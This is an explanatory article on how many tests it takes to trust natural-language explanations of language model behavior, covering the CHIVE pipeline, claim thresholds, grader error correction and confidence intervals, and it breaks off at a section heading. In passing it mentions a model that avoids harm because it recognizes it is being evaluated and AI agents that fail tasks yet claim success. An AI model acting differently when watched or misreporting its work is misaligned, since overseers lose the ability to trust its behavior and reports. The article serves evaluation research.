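# How many tests it takes to trust a natural-language explanation of a model's behavior

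## What a behavioral explanation claims and how it is tested

Developers do not write rules for what a language model will output, so when it does something odd, someone has to work out why afterwards. A behavioral explanation is a plain-language statement, usually a sentence or two long, of when or why a model produces a behavior, and a reader can use it to predict the model's outputs on new inputs. People write these explanations, and AI agents now write them by the thousand. To check one, a tester gives the model an input and compares the output with the prediction. Each comparison is a probe. (Researchers also use this word for a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations.) Probes take time and money, so every check stops after a limited number of them.

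A few dozen responses can provide useful evidence about an explanation. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), an automated pipeline that looks for unexpected model behavior and tries to explain it. In one investigation, a user asked Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model from Google, to explain a 50-line animation script containing a function `randomNum(max, min)`. The function picks a random whole number from 0 up to one less than `max`, then adds `min`, so `randomNum(10, 2)` returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma answered 2 to 9, and it misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses to the same prompt. Renaming the parameters `a` and `b`, with the code otherwise unchanged, reduced this to 1 of 30. CHIVE's explanation is that parameter names suggesting a range mislead Gemma.

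Those 60 responses show that renaming the parameters nearly removes the error on this prompt, and the gap is far too wide to be due to chance. They don't show whether Gemma also makes errors with `max` and `min` in similar scripts, and they show almost nothing about code in general. To learn about similar scripts, a tester would have to run them, since another thousand responses to this prompt would not help.

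The renaming also leaves the reason partly open, because it replaced "max" and "min" with meaningless letters and so removed each word and their pairing at once. Further edits, each with its own 30 responses, narrow this down. Gemma got the range wrong about 17% of the time when only `max` was replaced and about 7% when only `min` was, so the error seems to depend on the pair. With the names `upper` and `lower`, the error rate was 57%. Adding a comment in the code that stated what each parameter really does barely helped, with an error rate of 73%. These results are decent evidence for the explanation, but they all concern one function.

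### Judging an explanation by the predictions it allows

Nobody can check the Gemma explanation against the right answer because the true causes of a model's behavior are usually unknown, as Karvonen and colleagues point out. They instead use counterfactual simulatability, a standard by which an explanation is good if it helps someone predict what the model will do on related inputs. A counterfactual is a variant of the original input, such as the script with its parameters renamed.

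Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, proposed two exercises for testing explanations on human subjects. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the output and works out what change to the input would produce a different one. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, reversed the second exercise by showing people an edited input and asking for the model's new output, which is easier to run at scale. Their explanations were mostly algorithmic, such as scores for how much each word mattered. Only one of the five methods they tried on students clearly improved counterfactual predictions.

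Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, were the first to apply the test to explanations in free-form language. Suppose a model answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader will expect it to answer "yes" for penguins too. If it answers "no", the explanation has misled the reader, even though the second answer is correct. Chen and colleagues generated ten such follow-up questions per explanation on a set of yes/no factual questions, and six on a task of choosing the better of two replies, then counted how often the expected answer matched the model's actual answer. The match rate averaged 79.8% on the first task and 89.0% on the second. It had almost no correlation (0.012) with how plausible people found the explanations, so judging an explanation's plausibility is no substitute for testing it.

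*Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extends the test from yes/no answers to generated text. Explanations helped people predict news summaries but did poorly on medical suggestions. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) has the predictor guess twice, first without the explanation and then with it, and credits the explanation only with the improvement.

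Mills, Su and colleagues (2023), in *ALMANACS*, argue for testing explanations by prediction because a fully accurate and complete explanation would let a reader predict the model's behavior on new inputs. An explanation that fails this test must therefore be inaccurate or incomplete. Passing does not show that an explanation is accurate and complete, because a reader can predict well for reasons unrelated to it. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found that language models standing in for human readers often solved the underlying task themselves, and that adding explanations changed few of their predictions.

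Some explanations are also hard to test because the right counterfactual is hard to build. *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, the forum version of the CHIVE write-up, gives the example of an explanation that a model refrained from serious harm because it recognized that it was being evaluated. The obvious test is to make the scenario more realistic and see whether the model then causes harm, but it is hard to build a realistic scenario in which a model could kill someone.

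### How CHIVE runs the test

CHIVE has four steps. In the first, sampling, the target model answers each of thousands of prompts 30 times, with its usual randomness left on. Most of the prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and chatbots.

An investigator model, typically Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, then screens the behaviors. It reads all the responses to a prompt and rates how unexpected the behavior is. It drops behaviors that appear in fewer than 30% of responses, since chance distorts those more. For each behavior it keeps, it writes a yes/no question that can be answered from a single response, and that question stays fixed from then on.

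In the third step, the investigation itself, an agent edits the prompt, samples new responses, and has a grader (the person or model that decides whether a response shows the behavior) answer the fixed question about each one. The share of yes answers is the behavior rate. The agent repeats this with 5 to 15 edits, some meant to confirm its favored cause and others to rule out alternatives. In the fourth step, verification, a judge model reads the experiments and scores how well they support the explanation. For evaluation data, CHIVE keeps only explanations that score at least 8 out of 10. A complete investigation costs one or two dollars.

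Karvonen and colleagues still do not treat the written explanation as ground truth. They expect many explanations to be partly wrong or to miss an important cause, and the Gemma record supports this. The agent considered the idea that Gemma was avoiding pointing out a bug in order to stay helpful. It marked the idea as refuted because Gemma still got the range wrong 43% of the time when the prompt asked for bugs. But the rate without that request was 87%, so asking for bugs cut the errors by about half, and the test does little to show that this avoidance was irrelevant.

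Karvonen and colleagues rely on the measured result of each edit. They turn these results into claims. A claim is a single testable prediction with a stated behavior, set of inputs and threshold. The threshold is the size of effect at which the claim counts as true, which is 30 percentage points in CHIVE.

### Four kinds of claim

A tester can draw at least four claims from the explanation "Gemma misreads the range because of the parameter names," and evidence for one may do little to support another.

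The most modest claim is about the rate of a behavior on one prompt, such as that Gemma misstates the range in most of its responses to this script. Testing it means running the same prompt many times and counting the responses that misstate the range. The only source of chance is the model's own randomness, so enough responses will give the rate to any desired precision.

Testing a claim about the effect of an edit requires two batches of responses, one from before the edit and one from after. The edit must change only one thing, because resampling can't show which of several changes caused the effect. CHIVE has a model flag edits that change more than one thing, which removes about a tenth of the claims. It also gives a description of each edit to a fresh agent, which makes the edit again in its own way. About 90% of claims still hold after this second check. In the rest, the effect may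 have depended on the exact wording of the first edit, which is a reason to be careful with any result from a single version of an edit.

A claim about accuracy over a population of inputs is different because testing it requires a sample of inputs. The population the explanation is meant to cover is called the target distribution, and 30 responses to one script still cover only one input from it. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested a claim of this kind. They asked 18 models yes/no questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and had other models predict each model's answers for patients who differed from the original in at most two respects. Across 7,000 pairs of questions, seeing a model's own explanation raised the accuracy of these predictions by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, depending on the model.

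That is solid evidence about short structured questions. On odd behavior in open-ended prompts, Karvonen and colleagues found that explanations from two ordinary, untrained models did not help predictors. Both results can be right, since the target distributions and the models differ. Chen and colleagues note that the score in their own study depends on which counterfactuals the tester generates, and they say the people who use a model should decide which ones they care about.

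The fourth kind says that something never happens. One failure disproves such a claim, but no number of successes can prove it. "With neutral parameter names, Gemma never misstates the range" is false if the grader was right, because 1 of the 30 responses after the renaming misstated it. Even if Gemma made the error in 5% of such responses, a batch of 30 would contain no errors about 21% of the time. A tester can show that failures are rarer than some stated rate, but to go further, the tester has to search for the inputs where failure is most likely.

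### Explanations of behavior and explanations of features

Researchers also write plain-language descriptions of what happens inside a model. A feature explanation, such as "Active on names that suggest a range", describes what makes a neuron or a learned feature activate. A learned feature is a recurring pattern in the model's internal numbers that a second network has learned to pick out. Mills and colleagues cite a project that produced an explanation for every neuron in GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters, and observe that people could not evaluate them all.

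Explaining a model's behavior is different from describing one of its internal features. Karvonen and colleagues explain only behavior, not the model's internal computation or the training data behind it. A feature could be active on `max` and `min` every time, as described, while something else causes Gemma's mistake.

Still, testers check feature explanations and behavioral explanations in the same way. They have no correct description to compare either one with, but they can run the model on new text. For a feature explanation, the tester uses the description to predict where in a new passage the feature will be active, then runs the model to check. A feature's activation on a fixed piece of text is the same on every run, while sampled responses vary, so only the behavioral test needs many samples from one prompt.

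### What chance does to a small test

A model's responses vary, so a rate measured on a few of them will usually differ from the model's true rate. This difference is called sampling error. If a model makes a mistake half the time, a batch of 30 responses will contain exactly 15 mistakes only 14% of the time, and in about one batch in five the observed rate will be below 40% or above 60%. Gemma got the range wrong in 28 of 30 responses when given the function on its own and in 26 of 30 when given the whole script, a difference small enough to be sampling error.

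A confidence interval puts a range around a measured rate to allow for this. The method for computing it has to produce ranges that contain the true value in a stated share of repetitions, commonly 95%. For Gemma's 26 errors in 30, a standard method gives 69% to 96%. For 1 in 30 it gives 0.1% to 17%. Those are wide ranges, wider than many people would guess from 30 responses, but they are nowhere near each other. (The 95% describes how the method performs over many uses. Any particular range either contains the true rate or does not.)

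A false positive occurs when a tester concludes that there is an effect but none exists. Suppose a tester decides that an edit matters whenever the rate of the mistake changes by at least 30 percentage points, but the model makes the mistake half the time with or without the edit. The tester will wrongly conclude that the edit matters 2.7% of the time with 30 responses in each batch, and 26% of the time with 10.

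Power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size when that effect exists. With the same rule and the larger batches, the test detects an edit that truly raises the rate from 25% to 75% in 97% of runs. If the edit raises the rate from 35% to 65%, a real change of exactly 30 points, the power drops to 56%. Someone who runs that second experiment once, sees a change of 20 points and reports that the edit has no effect is wrong about the model, because the test was too weak to detect the effect reliably.

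## Writing a claim that can fail, grading it and setting the threshold

No set of responses could prove the explanation "The model flatters experts" wrong. If a surgeon received no compliments, its author could answer that the surgeon didn't come across as an expert, or that the model did flatter the surgeon, by agreeing. To make the explanation able to fail, a tester has to turn it into a claim by deciding what behavior to count, which inputs to use, what to compare against, and how large a difference is enough.

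A grader must be able to answer yes or no, from a single response, to whether the model showed the behavior. Flattery might mean complimenting the user, agreeing with the user's mistakes or softening a correction, and a model could easily do one without the others. A tester who picks compliments could ask, "Does the response praise the user's knowledge, skill or judgment?" The tester should decide in advance how to grade borderline cases such as "Great question!", which praises the question and not the user, because graders disagree on such cases. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) gives an example from AI agents that fail a task and then either claim success or admit failure. A human checked 200 closing messages that text-matching rules had already sorted, and disagreed with the rules on 17. In 11 of the 17, the human found the message ambiguous because it mixed assertion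 with hedging. The check left out messages that the rules had marked ambiguous, so disagreement over all messages was probably more common.

The tester might draw the inputs at random from the medical questions in a log of real conversations. The claim then covers only medical questions, and extending it to lawyers and engineers would take further tests.

The comparison needs some thought. Adding "I'm a cardiologist" to a question and comparing it with the bare question isn't ideal, since any personal detail might make the model warmer. Adding "I'm a bus driver" to the other copy deals with that. (It still leaves expertise mixed up with social status. A judge asking about heart medication would help to separate them.)

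With a threshold of 30 percentage points, the finished claim is "On medical questions from this log, adding 'I'm a cardiologist' makes the share of responses that praise the user at least 30 points higher, on average, than adding 'I'm a bus driver'." If the real difference is 12 points, this claim is false, even though the model praises self-described cardiologists more often. A tester who cares about a 12-point difference needs a lower threshold and more responses.

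### CHIVE's template and its fixed question

In every claim, Karvonen and colleagues state the behavior, its baseline rate on the original prompt, the edit, and a prediction that the edit would change the rate by at least 30 points in either direction. In the claim about renaming Gemma's parameters `a` and `b`, the baseline is about 87%. The measured rate fell by 83 points, so the claim is true.

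The behavior field holds the yes/no question that CHIVE fixes during screening. Because the grader (Claude Sonnet 4.6) applies the same question to every version of the prompt, the rates are comparable across experiments. A fixed question also prevents the investigator from redefining the error after an edit gives an awkward result. CHIVE also hides each edit's effect from the model that describes the edit, so the description can't hint at the result.

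A question fixed early can still be a bad one. In the Gemma case, the grader answers yes if the response puts the top of the range at or near `max`, and no if the response gets the range right or doesn't summarize it at all. An edit that led Gemma to skip the range would therefore lower the "error rate" without making Gemma better at reading the function. The judge in CHIVE's verification step considers whether the question captures the behavior fairly, but only after the experiments are over. A third answer, for responses that never mention the range, would have avoided the problem.

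The phrase "in either direction" also makes the claim easier to pass. An explanation usually implies that an edit will change the behavior in one particular direction. If telling Gemma to be careful raised the error rate by 40 points, a claim of this form would be true even though the result made the explanation less plausible. The cardiologist claim avoids this problem by specifying a direction.

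### Two thresholds with a gap between them

The claim concerns a change of 30 points, but CHIVE labels it true only if the measured change is at least 50 points and false only if it is at most 15. Claims in between are left out of the dataset.

The reason is sampling error. Suppose an edit lowers the true rate of a behavior from 60% to 40%. The claim is false, because the drop is only 20 points. But with 30 responses in each batch, the measured drop will reach 30 points about a quarter of the time. The table compares a single threshold at 30 points with CHIVE's rule, using exact binomial probabilities for batches of 30.

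| Real drop | Single threshold: true | CHIVE: true | CHIVE: false | CHIVE: no label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points (60% to 40%) | 26% | 1% | 34% | 65% |
| 30 points (65% to 35%) | 56% | 7% | 11% | 82% |
| 40 points (70% to 30%) | 84% | 24% | 2% | 74% |

The gap cuts wrong labels from 26% to 1% for the 20-point drop, and from 16% to 2% for the 40-point drop, where the right label is "true". But it also makes CHIVE discard most claims about middling effects (last column).

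Small batches undo much of this. To save money, CHIVE samples only 10 responses per batch when it generates training data. At that size, a real 30-point drop has a 24.5% chance of showing up as 50 points or more, and a 23.8% chance of showing up as 15 points or less (or as a rise). Under the same rule, about half of such claims would get a label, and either label would be about equally likely. A real 20-point drop would get the label "true" 13% of the time.

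Two of the results from Gemma's script fall into the gap. The names `upper` and `lower` cut the error rate by exactly 30 points, so the claim about them is true as worded, but the effect is too small for a label. Asking Gemma to look for bugs cut the rate by 43 points, which is also too small. The explanatory comment cut it by only 13 points, so a claim about the comment would be false. A dataset built this way contains only clear effects and clear non-effects, so doing well on it is weaker evidence about cases like `upper` and `lower`, which people are most likely to argue about.

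Uncommon behaviors drop out too. The screening step removes those that occur less than 30% of the time, and the 50-point rule can exclude others. If a behavior occurs 40% of the time, an edit that eliminates it lowers the rate by only 40 points, so that edit can't produce a true claim. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge this and say that covering less frequent behaviors would take more responses per edit.

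The 30% screen inflates the baselines of some behaviors because CHIVE uses the same 30 responses to select a behavior and to measure its baseline. A behavior with a real rate of 25% will appear in at least 30% of a batch about a third of the time, and when it does, the measured rate averages 34%. An edit that does nothing will then seem to lower the rate by 9 points on average. This bias matters little when a claim needs a 50-point change, but it would matter a lot to someone who used the same screen with a 15-point threshold. Sampling a fresh baseline after the screen removes the bias.

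### Thresholds chosen after the results

The same result can pass at a threshold of 30 points and fail at 50, so a tester who sets the threshold after seeing the result can often choose one that the result passes. Suppose again that an edit has no effect on a behavior that occurs half the time. With 30 responses per batch, the measured change reaches 30 points in 2.7% of experiments and 20 points in 15.5%. A tester who plans on 30 but accepts 20 when the result falls short therefore has a 15.5% false positive rate, whatever the tester reports.

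A tester can change the grader as well as the threshold after seeing the results. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) studied researchers' use of language models to label text and then test a hypothesis on the labels. In 94.4% of cases where there was no true difference, at least one of the combinations of model and prompt it tried produced a statistically significant effect. The paper proposes pre-registration, in which researchers commit to their settings before seeing any results and then report the results from all of them. A tester can also publish the measured rate in every batch, which takes much less work and lets readers apply a different threshold.

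Researchers can set thresholds with a statistical test instead of a fixed number of points. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) did this with questions such as how many black spots there are on all the world's giraffes. The researchers asked a model, Qwen3.6-27B, for its estimate many times and found the median. Then they added an irrelevant note, for instance that an answer above the median would send money to a bad cause, and counted how many of the new estimates were above that median. They labeled the answers as shifted only when a strict significance test ruled out an even split. To label them as not shifted, they required an equivalence test, which assumes a sizable shift unless the data rule it out. Here the data had to show that between 35% and 65% of estimates fell above the median. They excluded all other cases as ambiguous.

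Unlike a fixed number of points, the equivalence test accounts for sample size. With 30 responses, it could never return "not shifted", because even a 15 to 15 split can't rule out a true share of 35%. With 100 responses, it would return "not shifted" for any count from 44 to 56. CHIVE's rule, by comparison, can label an edit as having no real effect from only 10 responses a side.

### Scores that need no threshold

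A second threshold, which people sometimes confuse with the first, applies when a predictor reads an explanation and gives the probability that a claim is true. It determines which probabilities count as a yes, and accuracy is usually calculated with it set at 50%. Suppose a predictor assigns 45%, 40% and 35% to three true claims, and 30%, 20% and 10% to three false ones. All six count as a no, so the predictor's accuracy is 50%, no better than guessing, even though it ranked every true claim above every false one.

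AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures that ranking. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) describes it as the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the predictor above gets a perfect 1. But a person acting on that predictor's probabilities would still have made three mistakes out of six, so AUROC can't replace accuracy when the question is whether an explanation leads to good decisions. Karvonen and colleagues report both accuracy and AUROC, which is sensible because a predictor can rank claims well while being too cautious about all of them.

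AUROC also depends on the threshold used to label claims true or false. Leaving out borderline claims makes the rest easier to rank.

A tester can avoid both thresholds by asking for a prediction of the rate itself. In one of the training tasks in *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight*, a model predicts how often a behavior will occur on an edited prompt and is penalized by the squared difference between its prediction and the measured rate (the Brier score). Predicting 80% when the measured rate is 60% gives a penalty of 0.04. Because each rate rests on only 10 responses, the researchers pull extreme results inwards, so that 0 out of 10 counts as 4.5% instead of zero. This design seems better for middling effects. A tester would no longer have to call a claim about `upper` and `lower` true or false, and a predictor that expected a drop of about 30 points would get full credit.

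### When the grader is wrong

All of these numbers depend on the grader being right about every response. Sensitivity and specificity measure its accuracy. Sensitivity is the rate at which the grader flags responses that have the behavior, and specificity is the rate at which it doesn't flag responses that lack it. The false-positive rate is 1 minus the specificity.

Suppose a model threatens the user in 2% of its responses, and the grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 3%. Out of 10,000 responses, 200 contain threats and the grader flags 180 of them. It also flags 294 of the 9,800 harmless ones. In total it flags 474 responses, or 4.7%, which is more than double the true rate, and 62% of those it flags are harmless.

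A tester who knows the grader's error rates can undo this:

corrected rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here the formula gives (0.0474 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.97 − 1), or 0.0174 / 0.87, which recovers the true rate of 2%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for model graders. The observed rate is the true rate times the sensitivity, plus the remaining share of responses times the false-positive rate. Solving for the true rate gives the formula.

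Without the correction, a confidence interval can be badly wrong. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, simulated a grader with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%. The usual 95% interval around the raw rate almost never contained the true value, except at a few true rates where the grader's false positives and false negatives cancelled. The corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time.

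That cancellation can mislead even a tester who has checked the grader. The grader in the threat example overstates the rate of behaviors rarer than 23%, understates the rate of more common ones, and reports the correct rate at 23%. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a careful check of a model that graded whether responses declined to answer for lack of knowledge. On 200 responses, the grader agreed with human labels 89% of the time and found a rate of 44%, compared with the humans' 46%. The paper correctly concludes that the errors don't systematically shift the rate on that sample. But the figures imply about 13 missed cases and 9 false alarms, which give a sensitivity of about 86% and a specificity of about 92%. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the grader would report a rate of about 10% on prompts where only 2% of responses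 abstained.

Grader errors distort claims about the effect of an edit less, as long as the grader makes errors at the same rates before and after the edit. The false alarms then largely cancel, and the measured change equals the real change times the formula's denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, which statisticians call Youden's J. J is 0.87 in the threat example, so a real 30-point change would be measured as 26 points. Some graders in use are much worse. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) compared its safety grader with a human on 200 responses and found 80% agreement. Its detailed figures fit a sensitivity of 76% and a specificity of about 84%, which makes J about 0.6. With that grader, a real 50-point change would be measured as 30 points, and a solid effect would tend to get no label under CHIVE's thresholds.

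### What it costs to measure the grader's errors

Nobody knows a grader's sensitivity and specificity in advance. A tester has to estimate them from responses that a human has also labeled, and the uncertainty in those estimates carries over into the corrected rate. The variance formula that Lee and colleagues derive shows how:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / J²

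Here p is the observed rate over n graded responses, θ is the corrected rate, q₀ is the grader's specificity and q₁ is its sensitivity. The human labeled m₀ responses without the behavior and m₁ with it. Grading more responses shrinks only the first term. A poor grader inflates every term, because all of them are divided by J².

Applied to the threat example with 10,000 graded responses, the formula gives the approximate 95% intervals in the first three rows of the table.

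| How the tester estimates the 2% rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Corrected, with the grader's error rates known exactly | 1.5% to 2.5% |
| Corrected, with 100 human-labeled threats and 100 harmless responses | 0% to 5.8% |
| Corrected, with 1,000 randomly chosen human-labeled responses | 0.7% to 3.3% |
| Those 1,000 human labels alone, with no grader | 1.1% to 2.9% |

With 200 human labels, the tester can't tell whether the model threatens people in 5% of its responses or never. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the false-positive rate. An error of one percentage point in that rate shifts the estimate by more than a point, because the rate applies to the 98% of responses that are harmless.

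In the last two rows, someone who already has 1,000 human labels would do better to ignore the grader's 10,000 verdicts. Lee and colleagues find that their correction is most likely to beat human labels alone when the true rate is near 50% and the grader is accurate. None of the seven graders they examined was good enough on Chatbot Arena, a benchmark where people vote on which of two replies is better, though a fairly small model was good enough on an easier benchmark.

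Their paper also includes a case where about 200 human labels bring the interval below 10 points, but that number shouldn't be used as a rule of thumb. The grader in that case has a 30% false-positive rate and flags 30% of responses, as it would if the behavior never occurred. The corrected rate is therefore zero, and the interval can extend only upwards. If the same grader flagged half of the responses, 200 labels split evenly would leave an interval about 21 points wide.

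Estimating sensitivity for a rare behavior takes a lot of human reading. With 30 positive cases and a measured sensitivity of 88%, Anglin calculates a 95% interval of 72% to 96%. If threats occur in 2% of responses, a person has to read about 1,500 random responses to find 30 of them.

Another method, prediction-powered inference, makes better use of the same labels. It starts from the rate in the human-labeled sample and uses the grader only to adjust for ways the sample is unusual. If the grader flags 6% of the labeled responses but 4.7% of all responses, the labeled sample probably contains too many threats, and the method lowers the estimate a little. The adjustment is smaller when the grader is worse, so a useless grader does little damage to the estimate. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for how much the grader adds, based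 on its squared correlation with the human labels. In the threat example the squared correlation is 0.33, so 1,000 labels with the grader give about the same precision as 1,420 labels without it, and the interval narrows to between 1.3% and 2.7%. Arawjo recommends aiming for a squared correlation of at least 0.4 and dropping the grader if it is below about 0.2.

The older Rogan–Gladen formula has one advantage over prediction-powered inference, which needs a random sample of the responses under study. The formula works with any labeled set on which the grader makes errors at the same rates as on those responses, so a tester can look for extra threats to label.

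A tester who only needs to show that a failure is rarer than some limit can adjust the threshold instead of the observed rate. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, first convert the limit into the rate that the grader would report. For the threat grader, a true rate of 5% corresponds to an observed 7.35%. They then subtract a margin for the uncertainty in both the graded sample and the grader's error rates. With 10,000 graded responses and human labels for 100 threats and 100 harmless responses, the threshold drops to about 4.6%. A model that makes threats 2% of the time would show 4.7% on average, so it would fail more often than not. With 1,000 labeled harmless responses instead of 100, the threshold rises to about 6.4%, and the model passes comfortably. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also combines a small human-labeled set with a large graded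 one, but estimates the failure rate by constrained maximum likelihood.

### When an edit changes the grader's errors

Using one set of error rates for both the original prompt and the edited one is risky, because an edit can change the grader's behavior as well as the model's. Arawjo illustrates this with simulated data on an AI tool that writes feedback for people practicing job interviews. The grader looks excellent by the usual standards, with an agreement score of 0.83 out of 1, but it gives longer feedback higher grades. A new prompt improves the feedback by 1.5 points out of 25 but also makes it shorter, and the raw grades differ by −0.08 points, which hides the improvement. With human labels for just 15 items under each prompt, prediction-powered inference estimates a gain of 1.43 points, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32.

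Conversely, in Arawjo's simulations of yes/no grading, tests on raw grades found differences that didn't exist about 37% of the time, even with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and researchers conventionally call anything above 0.8 "almost perfect".) The correction is therefore still necessary when agreement with humans is high.

Correcting a grader's results can make the estimated difference between two models less accurate if the correction assumes the same error rates for both. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had a grader mark two models' answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The grader was mediocre at judging Qwen's answers, with a J of 0.38, and nearly useless on Gemma's, with a J of 0.09. Its raw grades put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models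 with one shared set of error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval from 19 to 49 points behind. Estimating the error rates separately for each model produced an interval more than 100 points wide. Prediction-powered inference correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, and its interval excluded the true difference. Fiedler advises weakening the claim in such cases, and it is hard to see what else a tester could do with a grader like that.

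The same problem can affect the cardiologist claim. A grader that sees "I'm a cardiologist" may mistake ordinary politeness for deference, so the tester should show it only the response. Even then, responses to cardiologists will probably be more technical, which could affect the grader in unforeseen ways, so the tester needs human labels for responses to both versions of the prompt.

Those labels also contain errors, as *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out, and the errors can badly distort the grader's measured sensitivity when the behavior is rare. Suppose the human in the threat example catches every threat but also mislabels 2% of harmless responses as threats. About half of the responses labeled as threats are then harmless. If the grader's mistakes are unrelated to the human's, its measured sensitivity will be about 47% instead of 90%. A tester who knows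 the human's error rates can correct for them too, but measuring them takes another round of labeling.

Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels for each condition and treats 15 as the minimum. The labels must come from a random sample, and nobody should have used them to tune the grader's prompt, since a grader tuned on particular responses will look more accurate on them than it really is. A single CHIVE comparison has two batches of 30 responses, so 30 labels per condition would cover every response. A person can grade them all, and the corrections become worthwhile only when there are far more responses than people are willing to read.

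## How many probes a single claim needs

An explanation that correctly predicts 90% of outputs has about a 12% chance of getting 20 probes out of 20 right. A perfect score on 20 probes therefore doesn't prove that an explanation is always right, even though the best-known formula for a confidence interval gives a range from 100% to 100% for that score.

The formula takes the observed rate p̂ from n probes and adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors:

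p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

Statisticians call this the Wald or normal-approximation interval. It treats the observed rate as if it followed a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, 95% of which lies within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean. Because it estimates the uncertainty from the observed rate alone, the interval shrinks to a point when the sample has no failures and 1 − p̂ is zero. For Gemma's 1 error in 30 after the renaming, the formula gives −3% to 10%, although a rate can't be negative.

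Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how often such intervals contain the true value (their coverage). The CLT, or central limit theorem, justifies the normal approximation for large samples. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0% and 100%, and for each one simulated 200 test sets at each of four sizes: 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and coverage was lower for smaller sets.

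Coverage falls furthest below that average when the true rate is near 0% or 100%. If an explanation's true accuracy is 98%, a batch of 30 probes will contain no failures 55% of the time, and the interval from any such batch will miss the true accuracy. The "95%" interval therefore covers the true accuracy only about 45% of the time. Arawjo ran newer simulations with more of the true rates near 0% and 100%, and found average coverage of 69% with 15 observations and 91% with 100.

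Adding data doesn't steadily improve the Wald interval's coverage. When the true rate is 50%, coverage is 95.1% with 17 observations and 91.9% with 40. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, called this behavior "chaotic" and warned against the textbook rules about when the Wald interval is safe. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, also fails when every observation is a success. Resampling 20 successes can only produce more successes, so the interval has zero width.

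### Three intervals that work

The Wilson interval keeps the normal approximation but asks a better question, namely which true rates would make the observed one unsurprising. It keeps every true rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, with the standard error calculated from the true rate instead of the observed one. Solving for the two ends gives

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96.

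The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities instead. Its lower end is the true rate at which a result at least as high as the observed one has a 2.5% chance, and its upper end is the rate at which a result at least as low has a 2.5% chance. The interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, and usually more often, so it tends to be wider than necessary.

The third method is Bayesian. It starts from a prior, a distribution describing what the tester believes about the rate before seeing data. If the prior treats all rates as equally likely, the updated belief, or posterior, after s successes and f failures is a Beta(1 + s, 1 + f) distribution. The interval is the middle 95% of the posterior.

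| Result | Wald | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson | Beta posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 20 | 100% to 100% | 83.9% to 100% | 83.2% to 100% | 83.9% to 99.9% |
| 26 of 30 | 74.5% to 98.8% | 70.3% to 94.7% | 69.3% to 96.2% | 70.2% to 94.5% |
| 1 of 30 | −3.1% to 9.8% | 0.6% to 16.7% | 0.1% to 17.2% | 0.8% to 16.7% |

The last three columns barely differ, so choosing among them matters much less than avoiding the first. Wilson is a good default. In Arawjo's simulations, its average coverage stayed between 94.6% and 96.0% at every sample size from 15 to 100, though it dropped to 90.8% in the worst condition. Clopper–Pearson is better when a wrong claim would have serious consequences, such as a claim that a model almost never does something dangerous, because its guarantee holds whatever the true rate is.

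The Beta posterior suits a tester who wants the probability that the accuracy exceeds some threshold, which a confidence interval doesn't give. After 20 successes in 20 probes, however, the middle 95% of the posterior excludes 100%, so a tester who thinks perfect accuracy is possible should report only the lower limit.

For small samples, Brown and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or a close relative of the Beta interval. NIST, the US standards agency, used to call the Wilson interval "Agresti–Coull" in its statistics handbook, which can cause confusion because most statisticians use that name for a slightly different formula.

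These intervals account only for chance in drawing the sample. *WordPolo* (2026), a word-game benchmark, reports Wilson intervals for four language models on 50 games and their results on 1,500. Three of the models had results on the 1,500 games that fell within their 50-game intervals. The fourth, a version of Qwen 3, fell from 36% (interval 24% to 50%) to 18%. If its true rate is 18%, a random sample of 50 games would show 36% or more about once in 500 tries, so the 50 games were probably easier for that model than the rest.

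### The interval for an edit's effect

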